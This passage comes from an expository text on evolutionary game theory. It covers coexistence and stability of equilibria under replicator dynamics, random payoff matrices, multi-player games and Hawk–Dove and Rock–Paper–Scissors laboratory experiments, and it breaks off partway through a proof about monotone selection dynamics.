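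Permanence requires an interior equilibrium, even when fitness is nonlinear, but the population need not ever reach it. Sigmund's survey describes the *hypercycle*, a ring in which each type's growth depends on the share of the type before it. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed it as a way for early self-copying molecules to survive together. An economic analogue would be a ring of five kinds of firm, each depending on the one before it for supplies. The hypercycle is permanent for any number of types, but with five or more types of equal strength, the interior equilibrium is unstable, and in simulations the shares keep cycling around it.

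### Long-run averages

Although such a population never settles, its interior equilibrium still determines the average shares. For any type, the growth rate of $x_i$ is $f_i - \bar f$. Averaged over a period of length $T$, this gives

$$\frac{\ln x_i(T) - \ln x_i(0)}{T} = \text{average of } f_i - \text{average of } \bar f.$$

Under permanence $x_i$ stays away from zero, so the numerator on the left stays bounded and the left side goes to zero as $T$ grows. All types therefore have the same average fitness in the long run. Because payoffs are linear, a type's average fitness over time equals its fitness at the average shares. The average shares therefore solve the equations for an interior equilibrium, which have only one solution under permanence.

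In a hypercycle of five equally strong types, each type's share therefore averages 20% over time, however widely it fluctuates. Sigmund points out that an equilibrium that is physically unattainable because it is unstable can still be observed as a time average.

The argument needs both assumptions. If fitness is nonlinear, the average of $f_i$ generally differs from $f_i$ at the average shares. If the population keeps returning closer and closer to the boundary, $\ln x_i$ can become so negative that the left side does not tend to zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the averages may then fail to converge. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, when the shares spiral outward, the types take turns dominating for longer and longer periods, which keeps shifting the average towards whichever type currently dominates.

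### How common are interior equilibria?

We can judge how demanding these conditions are by how often an interior equilibrium exists when all the payoffs are random. If the payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, the probability is $2^{1-n}$ for $n$ types, which is $1/2$ for two types, $1/4$ for three and $1/512$ for ten.

The reason is a symmetry. Subtracting the last type's fitness from each of the others turns the equilibrium conditions into

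$$\sum_j (a_{ij} - a_{nj})\,v_j = 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

These equations determine the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ up to a common factor. Dividing them by their sum gives positive shares exactly when they all have the same sign. If we reverse the sign of every payoff in column $j$, which lists what each type earns from meeting type $j$, the equations still hold provided $v_j$ changes sign too. There are $2^n$ ways to choose which columns to reverse, and each gives a different pattern of signs. Only two patterns, all plus and all minus, correspond to an interior equilibrium. Since payoffs are symmetric about zero, all $2^n$ tables are equally likely, so the probability of an interior equilibrium is $2/2^n = 2^{1-n}$.

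*On equilibrium properties of evolutionary multi-player games with random payoff matrices* (Han, Traulsen and Gokhale, 2012) uses a sign-reversal argument of this kind and states the result for any continuous distribution. That is correct for two types, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. With three or more types, the reversed column need not be as likely as the original unless the payoff distribution is symmetric. Suppose the distribution is so skewed that one payoff in each column is far larger than the others. Three types can then be equally fit only if each has its large payoff in a different column, which happens with probability $3!/3^3 = 2/9$ rather than $1/4$.

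Han and colleagues also show that the probability of a stable interior equilibrium is at most $2^{-n}$. Reversing the sign of every payoff keeps the equilibrium in place but reverses the motion around it, so at most half of the interior equilibria can be stable.

Smaller sets of types may still coexist when the full set cannot. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (Duong and Han, 2024) surveys work on how large these sets are at an evolutionarily stable state, a strong form of stable equilibrium. When payoffs are drawn from a uniform or normal distribution, the fraction of available types present in almost all of these states shrinks to zero as the number of types grows. Random payoffs are only a benchmark, because real types differ in systematic ways. In the niche example, every type does worse against its own kind, and if this effect is strong enough, any number of types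 can coexist. If many kinds of firm or society do persist side by side, the explanation is more likely to be a structure like this, or too little time for some to die out, than a lucky combination of payoffs.

The benchmark also depends on what is random. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) studies two populations with two types each, for example firms and regulators. If payoffs within and between the populations are random, there is an equilibrium with all four types present in about 22% of cases. If the coefficients of the replicator equations are random instead, the figure is 8%. Existence also needs to be treated separately from stability. The probability of such an equilibrium is $1/4$ both when payoffs come only from meetings within each population and when they come only from meetings between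 the populations. A quarter of these equilibria are stable in the first case, but none attracts nearby populations in the second.

### Interactions among more than two players

Many interactions involve more than two parties at once. Suppose groups meet at random in threes, and each trio can build a dam that needs at least two builders. If the dam stands, all three groups gain 3, and each builder pays 1 whether or not the dam gets built. Building pays only if exactly one of the other two groups builds. With $x$ the share of builders, this happens with probability $2x(1-x)$, so the builders' fitness minus that of the others is

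$$3 \cdot 2x(1-x) - 1 = 6x(1-x) - 1.$$

This is zero at $x \approx 0.21$ and $x \approx 0.79$, so there are two interior equilibria. Builders gain share between these two points and lose it elsewhere. If more than 21% of groups are builders at the start, their share goes to 79%. If fewer than 21% are, builders die out because too few of them find a partner.

With $d$ players per interaction, fitness is a polynomial of degree $d-1$ in the shares, so two types can have up to $d-1$ interior equilibria. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, show that for $n$ types the maximum number of isolated interior equilibria is

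$$(d-1)^{n-1}.$$

The bound comes from counting the solutions of $n-1$ polynomial equations of degree $d-1$. It is 1 for pairwise interactions, as before, and 9 for four players and three types. Han and colleagues prove that, for any number of players and types, some payoffs reach the bound.

For two types, the signs of the payoff differences give a tighter limit. Let $\beta_k$ be the advantage of type 1 over type 2 when $k$ of the other players are of type 1. The number of interior equilibria is at most the number of sign changes in the sequence $\beta_0, \dots, \beta_{d-1}$. For the dam the sequence is $-1, 2, -1$, which has two sign changes. But sign changes don't guarantee that an interior equilibrium exists. If the dam were worth only 1.5 to each group, the sequence would be $-1, 0.5, -1$, which also has two sign changes, but the fitness difference would be $3x(1-x) - 1$, which is never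 above $-0.25$, so there would be no interior equilibrium. *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria* (Duong, Tran and Han, 2017) uses the sign rule to estimate how likely each number of equilibria is when payoffs are random.

The maximum turns out to be rare. Gokhale and Traulsen generated 100 million random games for each setting and found two or more interior equilibria in about 24% of those with four players and three types. Even for three players and two types, where the maximum is two, Han and colleagues calculate a probability of only $61/450$, or 13.6%, with uniformly distributed payoffs. Duong and Han (2014), in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, computed the average number of interior equilibria for normally distributed payoffs:

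| Types | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players | Maximum for 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 3.27 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 5.66 | 729 |

In pairwise games, adding types makes an interior equilibrium less likely. With five or more players, adding types raises the average number of equilibria. The figures for three and four types in games of more than two players rest on the simplifying assumption that the payoff differences between types are independent. These differences would be dependent if the payoffs themselves were independent, because each difference involves the payoff of the same reference type.

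For two types, the average number of interior equilibria grows roughly like $\sqrt{(d-1)/2}$ as the number of players $d$ increases. In *Persistence probability of a random polynomial arising from evolutionary game theory*, Can, Duong and Pham (2018) prove that the probability of having no interior equilibrium falls roughly exponentially with the square root of $d$. In *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, Duong and Han (2023) find that when it matters who takes which role, the average for two types is exactly $\tfrac12\sqrt{d-1}$. For large $d$, this is about 30% lower than when roles are interchangeable.

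Larger interactions make it easier for all types to coexist at equilibrium, but harder to predict which equilibrium a population will reach. Two regions with the same kinds of group and the same payoffs could keep different mixes of those groups indefinitely because they started from different shares. In pairwise interactions, two regions that are both at equilibrium with all types present cannot have different mixes.

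### Coexistence in a public goods game

*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) uses a model of cooperation to show how such an equilibrium can arise from the way people respond to one another. In experiments on contributions to a common fund, about 10% of participants match the average contribution of others up to about half of the maximum and, beyond that point, give less as others give more. Otsubo and colleagues simulated competition between this strategy, which they call hump-shaped, and those of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and conditional cooperators, who give more the more others give. The types are individuals' strategies, and new groups form at random in each generation.

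When the fund pays off only above a threshold, a lone unconditional cooperator among defectors cannot lift the group over it, so cooperators cannot spread from very small numbers, much as with the groups at the dam. A group of only hump players also stays below the threshold, but one unconditional cooperator is always enough to push it over. Cooperators therefore spread when they are rare among hump players, and hump players spread when they are rare among cooperators because they save part of the cost. For the same return on contributions, cooperators can coexist with hump players in groups of three or more, but with defectors only in groups of at least 11.

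This equilibrium is interior only in the game with its two types. In the game with all four types it lies on the boundary, so it must also resist invasion by the two missing types. In a representative case with groups of 12, the missing types, defectors and conditional cooperators, both earned less than the residents. Hump players could invade a mix of cooperators and defectors. In simulations with a fairly steep threshold and groups of 8 to 13, hump players made up about 55% of the population and unconditional cooperators about 24%, with mutation continually reintroducing the other types. In groups of 16, defectors became the most common type and average cooperation fell to about 5%.

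## When is an equilibrium with every type present stable?

At an interior equilibrium all types are equally fit, so selection leaves the shares alone. Stability depends on what happens to the fitnesses once a famine, say, or a wave of bankruptcies has pushed the shares away from that point. With two types the replicator equation is $dx/dt = x(1-x)\,g(x)$, where $g = f_1 - f_2$ is the fitness advantage of type 1. Let $\hat x$ be an interior equilibrium, so that $g(\hat x) = 0$, and let $u = x - \hat x$ be a small deviation from it. Then

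$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx \hat x(1-\hat x)\,g'(\hat x)\,u .$$

The deviation shrinks if $g$ slopes downward at the equilibrium and grows if $g$ slopes upward. For raiders and traders $g = 1-3x$, so the coefficient of $u$ at $x = 1/3$ is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot (-3) = -\tfrac23$ per century. If a defeat cuts the raiders' share from 33% to 30%, the share regains half of the loss in about a century. In the Stag Hunt the coefficient is $+\tfrac23$, so a small deviation doubles in about a century.

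The slope test also works when fitness is nonlinear. In the dam game, $g$ slopes upward at the lower equilibrium and downward at the upper one, so only the upper one is stable. If $g$ crosses zero several times, upward and downward crossings must alternate, and so must unstable and stable equilibria.

If the slope is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) gives the example of a type with payoff $(\tfrac12 - x)^3$ competing against a type that always earns 0. The population returns to $x = \tfrac12$, but slowly, because $du/dt \approx -u^3/4$ near that point. On the raiders' time scale, a deviation of 10 percentage points takes about 600 centuries to halve, and the next halving takes four times as long.

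### Evolutionarily stable states

With three or more types, a disturbance can shift the mix in many directions, and a population may recover from some shifts but not others. The best-known condition that covers all directions is evolutionary stability. Maynard Smith and Price had in mind a population in which every animal plays the same mixed strategy, such as fighting in a third of its encounters. They called the strategy evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants with a different strategy dies out. In most economic applications, each member instead sticks to one type, and the mix is the share of each type in the population.

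For such a population, a state $\hat x$ is an *evolutionarily stable state*, or ESS, if the mix $\hat x$ earns more against every nearby state $y$ than $y$ earns against itself:

$$\sum_i \hat x_i f_i(y) > \sum_i y_i f_i(y) \qquad \text{for all } y \neq \hat x \text{ near } \hat x .$$

Hofbauer and Sigmund split this into two conditions. First, no mix may earn more against $\hat x$ than $\hat x$ does, which makes $\hat x$ a Nash equilibrium. Second, if another mix $y$ earns as much against $\hat x$ as $\hat x$ does, then $\hat x$ must earn more against $y$ than $y$ does. At an interior equilibrium every mix earns the same against $\hat x$, so the first condition always holds and only the second needs to be checked.

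When payoffs are linear, that condition has a simple meaning. Write $z_i = y_i - \hat x_i$ for the change in the share of type $i$. The changes add up to zero. The shift changes the fitness of type $i$ by $(Az)_i$, where $A$ is the payoff table, and since all types were equally fit before the shift, the ESS inequality reduces to

$$\sum_i z_i\,(Az)_i < 0 .$$

$z_i$ is positive for types that gained share and negative for types that lost it. The inequality therefore requires the gainers' average fitness, weighted by how much each gained, to end up below the losers' average fitness, weighted by how much each lost. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call this property "self-defeating externalities". If members move only from type $j$ to type $i$, the property means that type $i$ becomes less fit relative to type $j$, which is the slope test when there are only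 two types.

The population can shift away from an interior equilibrium in every direction, and doubling a shift multiplies the sum by four without changing its sign. So if the inequality holds for all small shifts, it also holds for large ones, and the mix $\hat x$ earns more than the average in every other state $y$. At least one type must then also earn more than the average in $y$, so $y$ is not a Nash equilibrium.

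### Why every path leads to an interior ESS

The proof uses a quantity that keeps rising until the population reaches the equilibrium. Mathematicians call it a *Lyapunov function*. Here it is the logarithm of a weighted product of the shares, with the equilibrium shares as weights:

$$H(x) = \sum_i \hat x_i \ln x_i .$$

Since $\ln x_i$ grows at the rate $f_i - \bar f$, and the weights add up to 1,

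$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \sum_i \hat x_i f_i(x) - \sum_i x_i f_i(x).$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which $\hat x$ outperforms the current state. If $\hat x$ is an interior ESS and payoffs are linear, this margin is positive at every other state, so $H$ rises. For raiders and traders, $H$ rises at the rate $3(x-\tfrac13)^2$.

$H$ has its only maximum at $\hat x$ and falls to minus infinity as any share goes to zero. Because $H$ never falls over time, a population that starts with all types present cannot come arbitrarily close to losing one. On the part of the simplex that the population can still reach, the margin has a positive minimum outside any small neighbourhood of $\hat x$. If the population stayed outside such a neighbourhood, $H$ would grow without limit, but $H$ cannot exceed its value at $\hat x$. The population therefore comes arbitrarily close to $\hat x$, and it converges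 there because $H$ never falls.

Hofbauer and Sigmund trace this argument to a 1979 paper. A year earlier, Taylor and Jonker had proved that populations return to an ESS after small disturbances, but under a slightly stronger condition that rules out cases like the cubic payoff above. If payoffs are nonlinear, or if the ESS lies on the boundary, the ESS inequality may hold only near the ESS. The same argument then shows only that the state attracts populations that start close enough.

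The firms in separate niches satisfy the condition. A change $z_i$ in the share of type $i$ changes its fitness by $-c z_i$, so the sum is $-c\sum_i z_i^2$, which is negative for every shift. Every population with all three types therefore settles at the interior equilibrium when there is one. With $c = 6$, the equation linearised there has decay rates of about 1.2% and 2.4% a year, so any small deviation halves within about 56 years.

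Suppose the niches overlap, and each kind of firm also loses $d$ times the combined share of the other kinds. Since shares add up to 1, the others' share is $1 - x_i$, and the fitness becomes

$$f_i = r_i - d - (c-d)\,x_i .$$

The overlap has the same effect as a smaller $c$. The self-defeating property survives as long as firms compete more strongly with their own kind than with others ($c > d$), although the weakest type may now disappear. Hofbauer and Sandholm give a criterion for less regular cases. A game is stable in their sense if each type's harm to its own kind is at least half the total size of its effects on other types and their effects on it, whether good or bad. This criterion is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With three equally overlapping niches, it requires $c \ge 2d$, although $c > d$ is enough.

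### Rock–Paper–Scissors

In Rock–Paper–Scissors let a win again pay $w$, a loss $-l$ and a tie 0. At one third each, every type wins, loses and ties equally often, so this is an equilibrium for any positive $w$ and $l$. Whether the population returns to it depends on which of the two numbers is larger. The weighted product from the proof is now essentially $P = x_1x_2x_3$, and a short calculation gives

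$$\frac{d \ln P}{dt} = \frac{3}{2}\,(w-l)\sum_i \left(x_i - \tfrac13\right)^2 .$$

If a win raises payoff more than a loss lowers it ($w > l$), $P$ rises to its maximum, and every population with all three types spirals in to the equal mix. If $w < l$, $P$ falls towards zero and the population spirals out towards the boundary, as in the earlier example. If $w = l$, $P$ stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium forever along a closed curve.

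Near the equal mix, deviations decay at rate $(w-l)/6$, and one circuit takes $4\sqrt3\,\pi/(w+l)$. If a win adds 2 percentage points to annual growth and a loss subtracts 1, a circuit takes about 730 years, and each one is 30% as wide as the one before. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, a circuit takes about 1,090 years and the width stays the same. In both cases, a historian with 300 years of data would see one type rising and another falling, and could hardly tell from that whether the circuits were shrinking.

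These results assume that shares adjust continuously. If all groups instead reconsider at the same moment and then wait until the next step, the shares overshoot, because the fitness differences that groups respond to change as the shares move. In the example with a win of 2 and a loss of 1, suppose each step changes the shares by their initial rate of change times the interval between steps. If that interval is longer than about 43 years, shares near the equilibrium spiral outward instead of inward. With $w = l$, they spiral outward for any interval.

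The sizes of the wins and losses can differ between pairs of types. Christopher Zeeman proved in 1980 that every population with all three types converges to the equilibrium exactly when the product of the three wins exceeds the product of the three losses. This condition is weaker than evolutionary stability, so the equilibrium can attract all these populations without being evolutionarily stable.

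### Stable without being an ESS

Suppose every loss has a payoff of −1, and a win has a payoff of 2 for rock over scissors, 2 for scissors over paper, and 0.5 for paper over rock. The product of the win payoffs is 2, which exceeds the product of the loss sizes, 1, so every path that starts with all three types present converges to the equilibrium of 14/27 rock, 8/27 paper and 5/27 scissors. This equilibrium is not an ESS, however, because a small shift from paper to rock makes rock fitter relative to paper and so reinforces itself. For each unit of share moved, rock's payoff rises by 1 because rock players lose to paper less often, while paper's rises by only 0.5 because paper players have more rock to beat.

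The population still recovers because scissors lose share when there is more rock and less paper. This leaves rock players with fewer opponents they can beat. The ESS condition misses this indirect return because it covers only the immediate effect of a shift on the types whose shares changed.

Ross Cressman proved in 1990 that at an ESS the population's average strategy returns to equilibrium whatever mixed strategies the members use, provided that some combination of them yields the equilibrium mix. Ordinary stability does not guarantee this. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors game has an equilibrium that is stable but not an ESS, and the population consists of two kinds of mixed player, one leaning a little towards rock and the other equally far towards paper, so that their average is the equilibrium mix. Both play scissors equally often, so scissors cannot decline. If the rock-leaning kind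 gains a little share, it can become the fitter of the two, and the average then drifts away from the equilibrium. This matters for groups if a society can combine several ways of organising itself and pass on the combination, instead of belonging wholly to one type.

### Stability and mean fitness

A stable equilibrium need not have the highest mean fitness, even though selection favours types that are fitter than average. The raiders, for example, lower mean fitness when they invade. This is possible because selection depends only on the differences between types' fitnesses. Suppose raiding groups also spread disease, which reduces every group's fitness by three times the raiders' share. The stable equilibrium still has a raider share of one third, because the difference between raiders' and traders' fitness has not changed, but mean fitness there is now $-1/3$ instead of $2/3$. Other losses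 or gains shared by every group would change the mean by other amounts, so mean fitness at a stable equilibrium can take any value.

In a *partnership game* the two ideas do coincide. This is a game in which both parties to an encounter always receive the same payoff, so $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$. Neither can then gain at the other's expense. Mean fitness changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = 2\sum_i x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2 ,$$

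twice the variance of fitness in the population, and it rises until all the types present are equally fit. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in these games an ESS, an asymptotically stable state and a strict local maximum of mean fitness are all the same thing.

For example, two kinds of firm might form joint ventures and split the proceeds equally. Each partner earns 2 if the firms are of different kinds, 1 if both are of the first kind and 0 if both are of the second. If the first kind makes up a share $x$ of all firms, its advantage is $2 - 3x$, so the equilibrium is at $x = 2/3$. Mean fitness is $4x - 3x^2$, which is also highest at $x = 2/3$.

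Even then, the maximum may only be local. If two firms of the first kind earn 2 each when they work together, two of the second kind earn 1 each, and mixed ventures earn nothing, then a population of only the second kind is stable, even though a population of only the first kind would earn twice as much. Mean fitness would have to fall before the population could reach the better state, and selection in a partnership game never lowers mean fitness.

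### When two populations play only each other

So far any group could meet any other. Suppose instead that the raiding and trading groups live on two coasts, and that groups on the north coast meet only groups from the south coast. With $x$ for the share of raiders in the north and $y$ for their share in the south, the replicator equation for each coast is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-3y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1-3x).$$

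One third raiders on each coast is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. If $u$ and $v$ are small deviations from one third in the north and south, then $du/dt \approx -\tfrac23 v$ and $dv/dt \approx -\tfrac23 u$. The sum $u+v$ shrinks at a rate of $\tfrac23$ per century, as it did in a single population, but the difference $u-v$ grows at the same rate. A few extra raiders in the north make raiding more dangerous for southerners, so fewer of them raid. That makes raiding more profitable in the north, and eventually one coast has only raiders and the other only traders.

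The mixed equilibrium is not asymptotically stable because a coast's mix has no effect on its own payoffs, so extra raiders in the north don't directly make northern raiding less attractive. The same holds for any game between two separate populations. In the linear approximation, a deviation in one population's mix therefore has no direct effect on its own rate of change. This makes the eigenvalues add up to zero, so either some disturbance grows or, at best, none shrinks.

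Dividing both of the full equations by $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ changes the speed of travel but not the paths, and it makes the velocity of $x$ depend only on $y$ and the velocity of $y$ only on $x$. A patch of states then keeps the same area as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. Hofbauer and Sigmund report the general theorem that when two populations play only each other, a rest point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, which has a single type in each population. This is why Song and colleagues found no attracting mixed equilibria in random games where payoffs came only from meetings between populations.

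Hofbauer and Sandholm reach a corresponding result for self-defeating externalities. If all encounters are between the two populations, the effect of a joint shift is the effect of the northern change on southern payoffs plus the effect of the southern change on northern payoffs. Reversing only the northern change flips the sign of both terms, so a sum that is never positive for any shift must always be zero. A shift can therefore be strictly self-defeating only if some encounters take place within a population.

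A mixed equilibrium can still be stable in the weaker sense that nearby populations stay nearby. Suppose firms cut corners when inspectors are lax, and inspectors grow stricter when many firms cut corners. The two populations then cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove this weaker stability for mixed equilibria where the two sides' interests conflict, meaning that no joint deviation benefits both, counting only deviations that remain best replies to the equilibrium. With every type present, these are exactly the equilibria of games that become zero-sum when one side's payoffs are rescaled and terms outside its control are dropped. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that no other isolated mixed equilibrium is stable.

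*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) extends this idea to any number of players, each of which may stand for a large population. Players know only their own payoffs and adjust in a direction that improves them, not necessarily the best one. So and Ma call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if all eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every such way of adjusting, so that no small deviation grows or shrinks exponentially. Under mild conditions, they prove that an equilibrium surrounded by a region with this property is *strategically Pareto optimal*, meaning that no joint deviation would make everyone better off, counting only the part of each player's payoff that depends on the player's own choice.

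The two coasts fail this test. If the north deviates from the equilibrium mix by $u$ and the south by $v$, each coast gains an average of $-3uv$ compared with keeping to that mix. Both coasts gain if one raids more and the other less, and the population leaves the equilibrium in this direction. For inspectors and firms, the two gains have opposite signs.

So and Ma also study players who take small steps towards a slightly blurred best reply. If the equilibrium lies in a uniformly stable region, small enough steps always lead to a point near it. Players can make the remaining error as small as they like, and it is of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, then for some forms of blurring no step size works once the blurring is slight. The convergence result depends on the blurring because it pulls players towards the equilibrium, which the payoffs alone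 do not do.

Most real populations lie between the two extremes. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) gives weight $\kappa$ to encounters with the other population and $1-\kappa$ to encounters within one's own. On the two coasts, the difference $u-v$ then changes at the rate $-\tfrac23(1-2\kappa)$, so the mixed equilibrium is stable when $\kappa < 1/2$. In a Hawk–Dove game with an equilibrium of two thirds Hawks, the populations polarise fully only above $\kappa = 2/3$. For $\kappa$ between $1/2$ and $2/3$, one population is all Hawks and the other remains mixed. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the mixed population should be one-sixth Hawks.

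### Hawk–Dove in the laboratory

Comparing one population with two makes a sharp experimental test, because the predicted outcome changes while the payoffs stay the same. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions with 12 students each (10 in one case). A Hawk earned 15 against a Dove and nothing against another Hawk. A Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. With these payoffs, the predicted outcome is two thirds Hawks in a single population, but with two populations it is one group of Hawks earning 15 each and one group of Doves earning 3 each.

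Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer assigned random starting choices, labeled only A and B, and the students could switch whenever they liked while their earnings accumulated second by second. In ten periods each student played against everyone else, and in the other ten only against the members of the other half. The experimenters never told the students which rule applied, and the screen showed no obvious clue.

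Under the one-population rule, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. At the end of a period, the two halves of the group differed by about 23 percentage points, roughly what chance produces in groups of six. Under the two-population rule, the difference grew to 60 points. It fell short of the theoretical 100 because, on average, one or two players in the Dovish group still played Hawk and one in the Hawkish group still played Dove. The mixed equilibrium was fairer but lost more earnings to fights. Total earnings were 55% of the possible maximum with one population, against a prediction of 56%, and had risen to 77% by the end of a period with two.

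Which half became the Hawks depended on the previous period, but a large enough random shift in the starting choices could change it, as one would expect with two stable states. When the starting choices put the groups clearly on the same side as in the previous period, with one group above two thirds Hawks and the other below, they ended on that side about 90% of the time. When the starting choices put them clearly on the opposite side, they ended on each side about equally often.

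Earlier experiments had been less favourable. In Daniel Friedman's 1996 study, subjects chose simultaneously and repeated each game 10 to 16 times. Play came within one player of the predicted separation in only 14% of two-population cases. Continuous choice seems to have given play time to move away from the unstable equilibrium. Oprea and colleagues point out that any process in which the strategy with the higher payoff gains share has the same stable states in this game. Their results therefore support the stability analysis but do not show that people follow the replicator equation in particular.

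Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs and varied the weight on the other population in steps of 0.2. Groups stayed mixed at all three weights below one half and separated clearly when they met only outsiders. But Hawks were rarer than predicted in the mixed cases, separation was weaker at a weight of 0.8 than at 1, and the weight at which groups split varied noticeably between sessions. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) explain the first two discrepancies by random errors in people's choices. Errors move the share of Hawks from two thirds towards one half and keep a polarised group from becoming pure.

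A follow-up by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) covered 48 different coupled games. Play settled further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues at that state were small. This fits the slope test, in which a shallow slope means a weak pull back to equilibrium. The same amount of error can then keep the population further from equilibrium.

### Rock–Paper–Scissors in the laboratory

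Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested the prediction that cycles die out in one version of the game and persist in another. All their games had the same equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. In the stable game, the three wins earned 60, 60 and 30 more than a tie, and the three losses earned 12, 12 and 6 less. The unstable games swapped the sizes of the wins and losses.

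In each of 11 sessions, eight students played 25 three-minute periods against the average choice of the other players. They chose a mix of strategies by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each mix would currently earn. In the treatment closest to the theory, a player's mix moved gradually towards the chosen point and took ten seconds to cross from one corner to another.

The unstable games produced wide, persistent cycles, which changed direction when the experimenters reversed which strategy beat which. In the stable game the cycles were significantly smaller, but they did not die out. Even in later periods, the group's average mix remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium (any two corners of the triangle are about 1.4 apart). Averaged over time, however, play in the stable game with gradual adjustment was 24% rock, 26% paper and 50% scissors, almost exactly the equilibrium.

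Neither version fully matched the replicator equation. Under the equation, the population in the unstable games moves out to the edges of the triangle, but the observed cycles stayed well inside. They were also smaller than the cycles that arise if everyone always moves towards the best reply. Cason and colleagues find that a model in which players choose best replies imprecisely fits the size of the cycles better. Their explanation for why cycles persist in the stable game is that players overshoot when they adjust in large steps. With only eight players, disturbances from random choices may also have sustained a cycle that would otherwise have faded.

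The treatments in which players chose simultaneously every nine seconds are harder to interpret. Cason and colleagues counted cycles by recording how often, and in which direction, the average mix crossed a fixed line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle. They found no significant cycles in the stable game when players moved simultaneously. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two errors in the counting procedure, tries lines throughout the triangle and finds significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments. If the new count is right, cycling in the stable game was more widespread than the original analysis suggested, and the damping that the theory predicts is harder to find in groups of this size.

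## Why do all monotone selection dynamics have the same rest points?

In the stable Rock–Paper–Scissors game, the students' average choices came very close to the equilibrium, but their cycles did not follow the replicator equation. The rule by which shares change is even harder to identify outside the laboratory. Sandholm therefore groups rules into families, since knowing the family may be enough to draw conclusions about the population. Every rule in one large family has the same rest points as the replicator equation.

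### Three conditions on growth rates

A *selection dynamic* is any rule of the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,g_i(x), \qquad \sum_i x_i\,g_i(x) = 0.$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth rate of type $i$'s share. The factor $x_i$ keeps absent types absent, and the second equation keeps the shares summing to 1. The replicator equation is the case $g_i = f_i - \bar f$. The general form does not connect growth to fitness, so theorists add one of the following conditions.

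- The dynamic is *monotone* if $g_i > g_j$ exactly when $f_i > f_j$.
- It is *aggregate monotone* if it also ranks mixtures correctly. For any two mixtures $y$ and $z$, $\sum_i y_i g_i > \sum_i z_i g_i$ exactly when $\sum_i y_i f_i > \sum_i z_i f_i$.
- It is *payoff positive* if $g_i > 0$ exactly when $f_i > \bar f$.

The papers that introduced these conditions use different names for them. *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games* (Nachbar, 1990) calls the first condition "relative monotonicity" and calls payoff-positive dynamics "sign-preserving". *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (Friedman, 1991) calls monotone dynamics "order compatible". *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Games* (Samuelson and Zhang, 1992) introduced the terms "monotonic" and "aggregate monotonic".

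Every aggregate monotone dynamic is the replicator equation run at a speed that may change with the state, so $g_i = \omega(x)(f_i - \bar f)$ with $\omega(x) > 0$. It is therefore monotone and payoff positive. With two types, monotone and payoff-positive dynamics are the same, because a type is fitter than average exactly when it is fitter than the other type. With three types, a dynamic can be payoff positive without being monotone. Suppose three equally common types have fitness 5, 4 and 0, and their shares grow at rates 1, 2 and −3. The two types above the mean fitness of 3 grow and the type below it shrinks, as payoff positivity requires, but the fittest type doesn't grow fastest, so the dynamic is not monotone.

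One more assumption turns payoff positivity into aggregate monotonicity. Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer (2022), in *Excess payoff dynamics in games*, suppose that the change in a type's share depends only on the current shares and on the type's own *excess payoff* $f_i - \bar f$, and has the same sign as that excess. They prove that with three or more types, all present, such a dynamic must be aggregate monotone. To see why, fix the shares and write $u_i = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$. These numbers always add up to zero, and so must the resulting changes in the shares, $G_i(u_i)$. When only two of the $u_i$ differ from zero, one type's gain must equal the other's loss. Comparing the possible pairs among three types shows that every type has the same function $G$, with $G(-u) = -G(u)$. Setting three of the numbers to $u+v$, $-u$ and $-v$ and the rest to zero then gives

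$$G(u+v) = G(u) + G(v),$$

and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero. The change in share $i$ is therefore a constant times $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$. So if a payoff-positive rule differs from the replicator equation in more than speed, a type's growth must depend on something else besides its own excess payoff and the shares, such as how the other types' payoffs are spread around the mean.

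### The proof

Under every monotone dynamic, a population is at rest exactly when all the types present are equally fit.

Suppose first that the population is at rest. For each type present, $x_i g_i = 0$ and $x_i > 0$, so $g_i = 0$. If one of these types were fitter than another, monotonicity would give it a higher growth rate. Since all their growth rates are zero, they must be equally fit.

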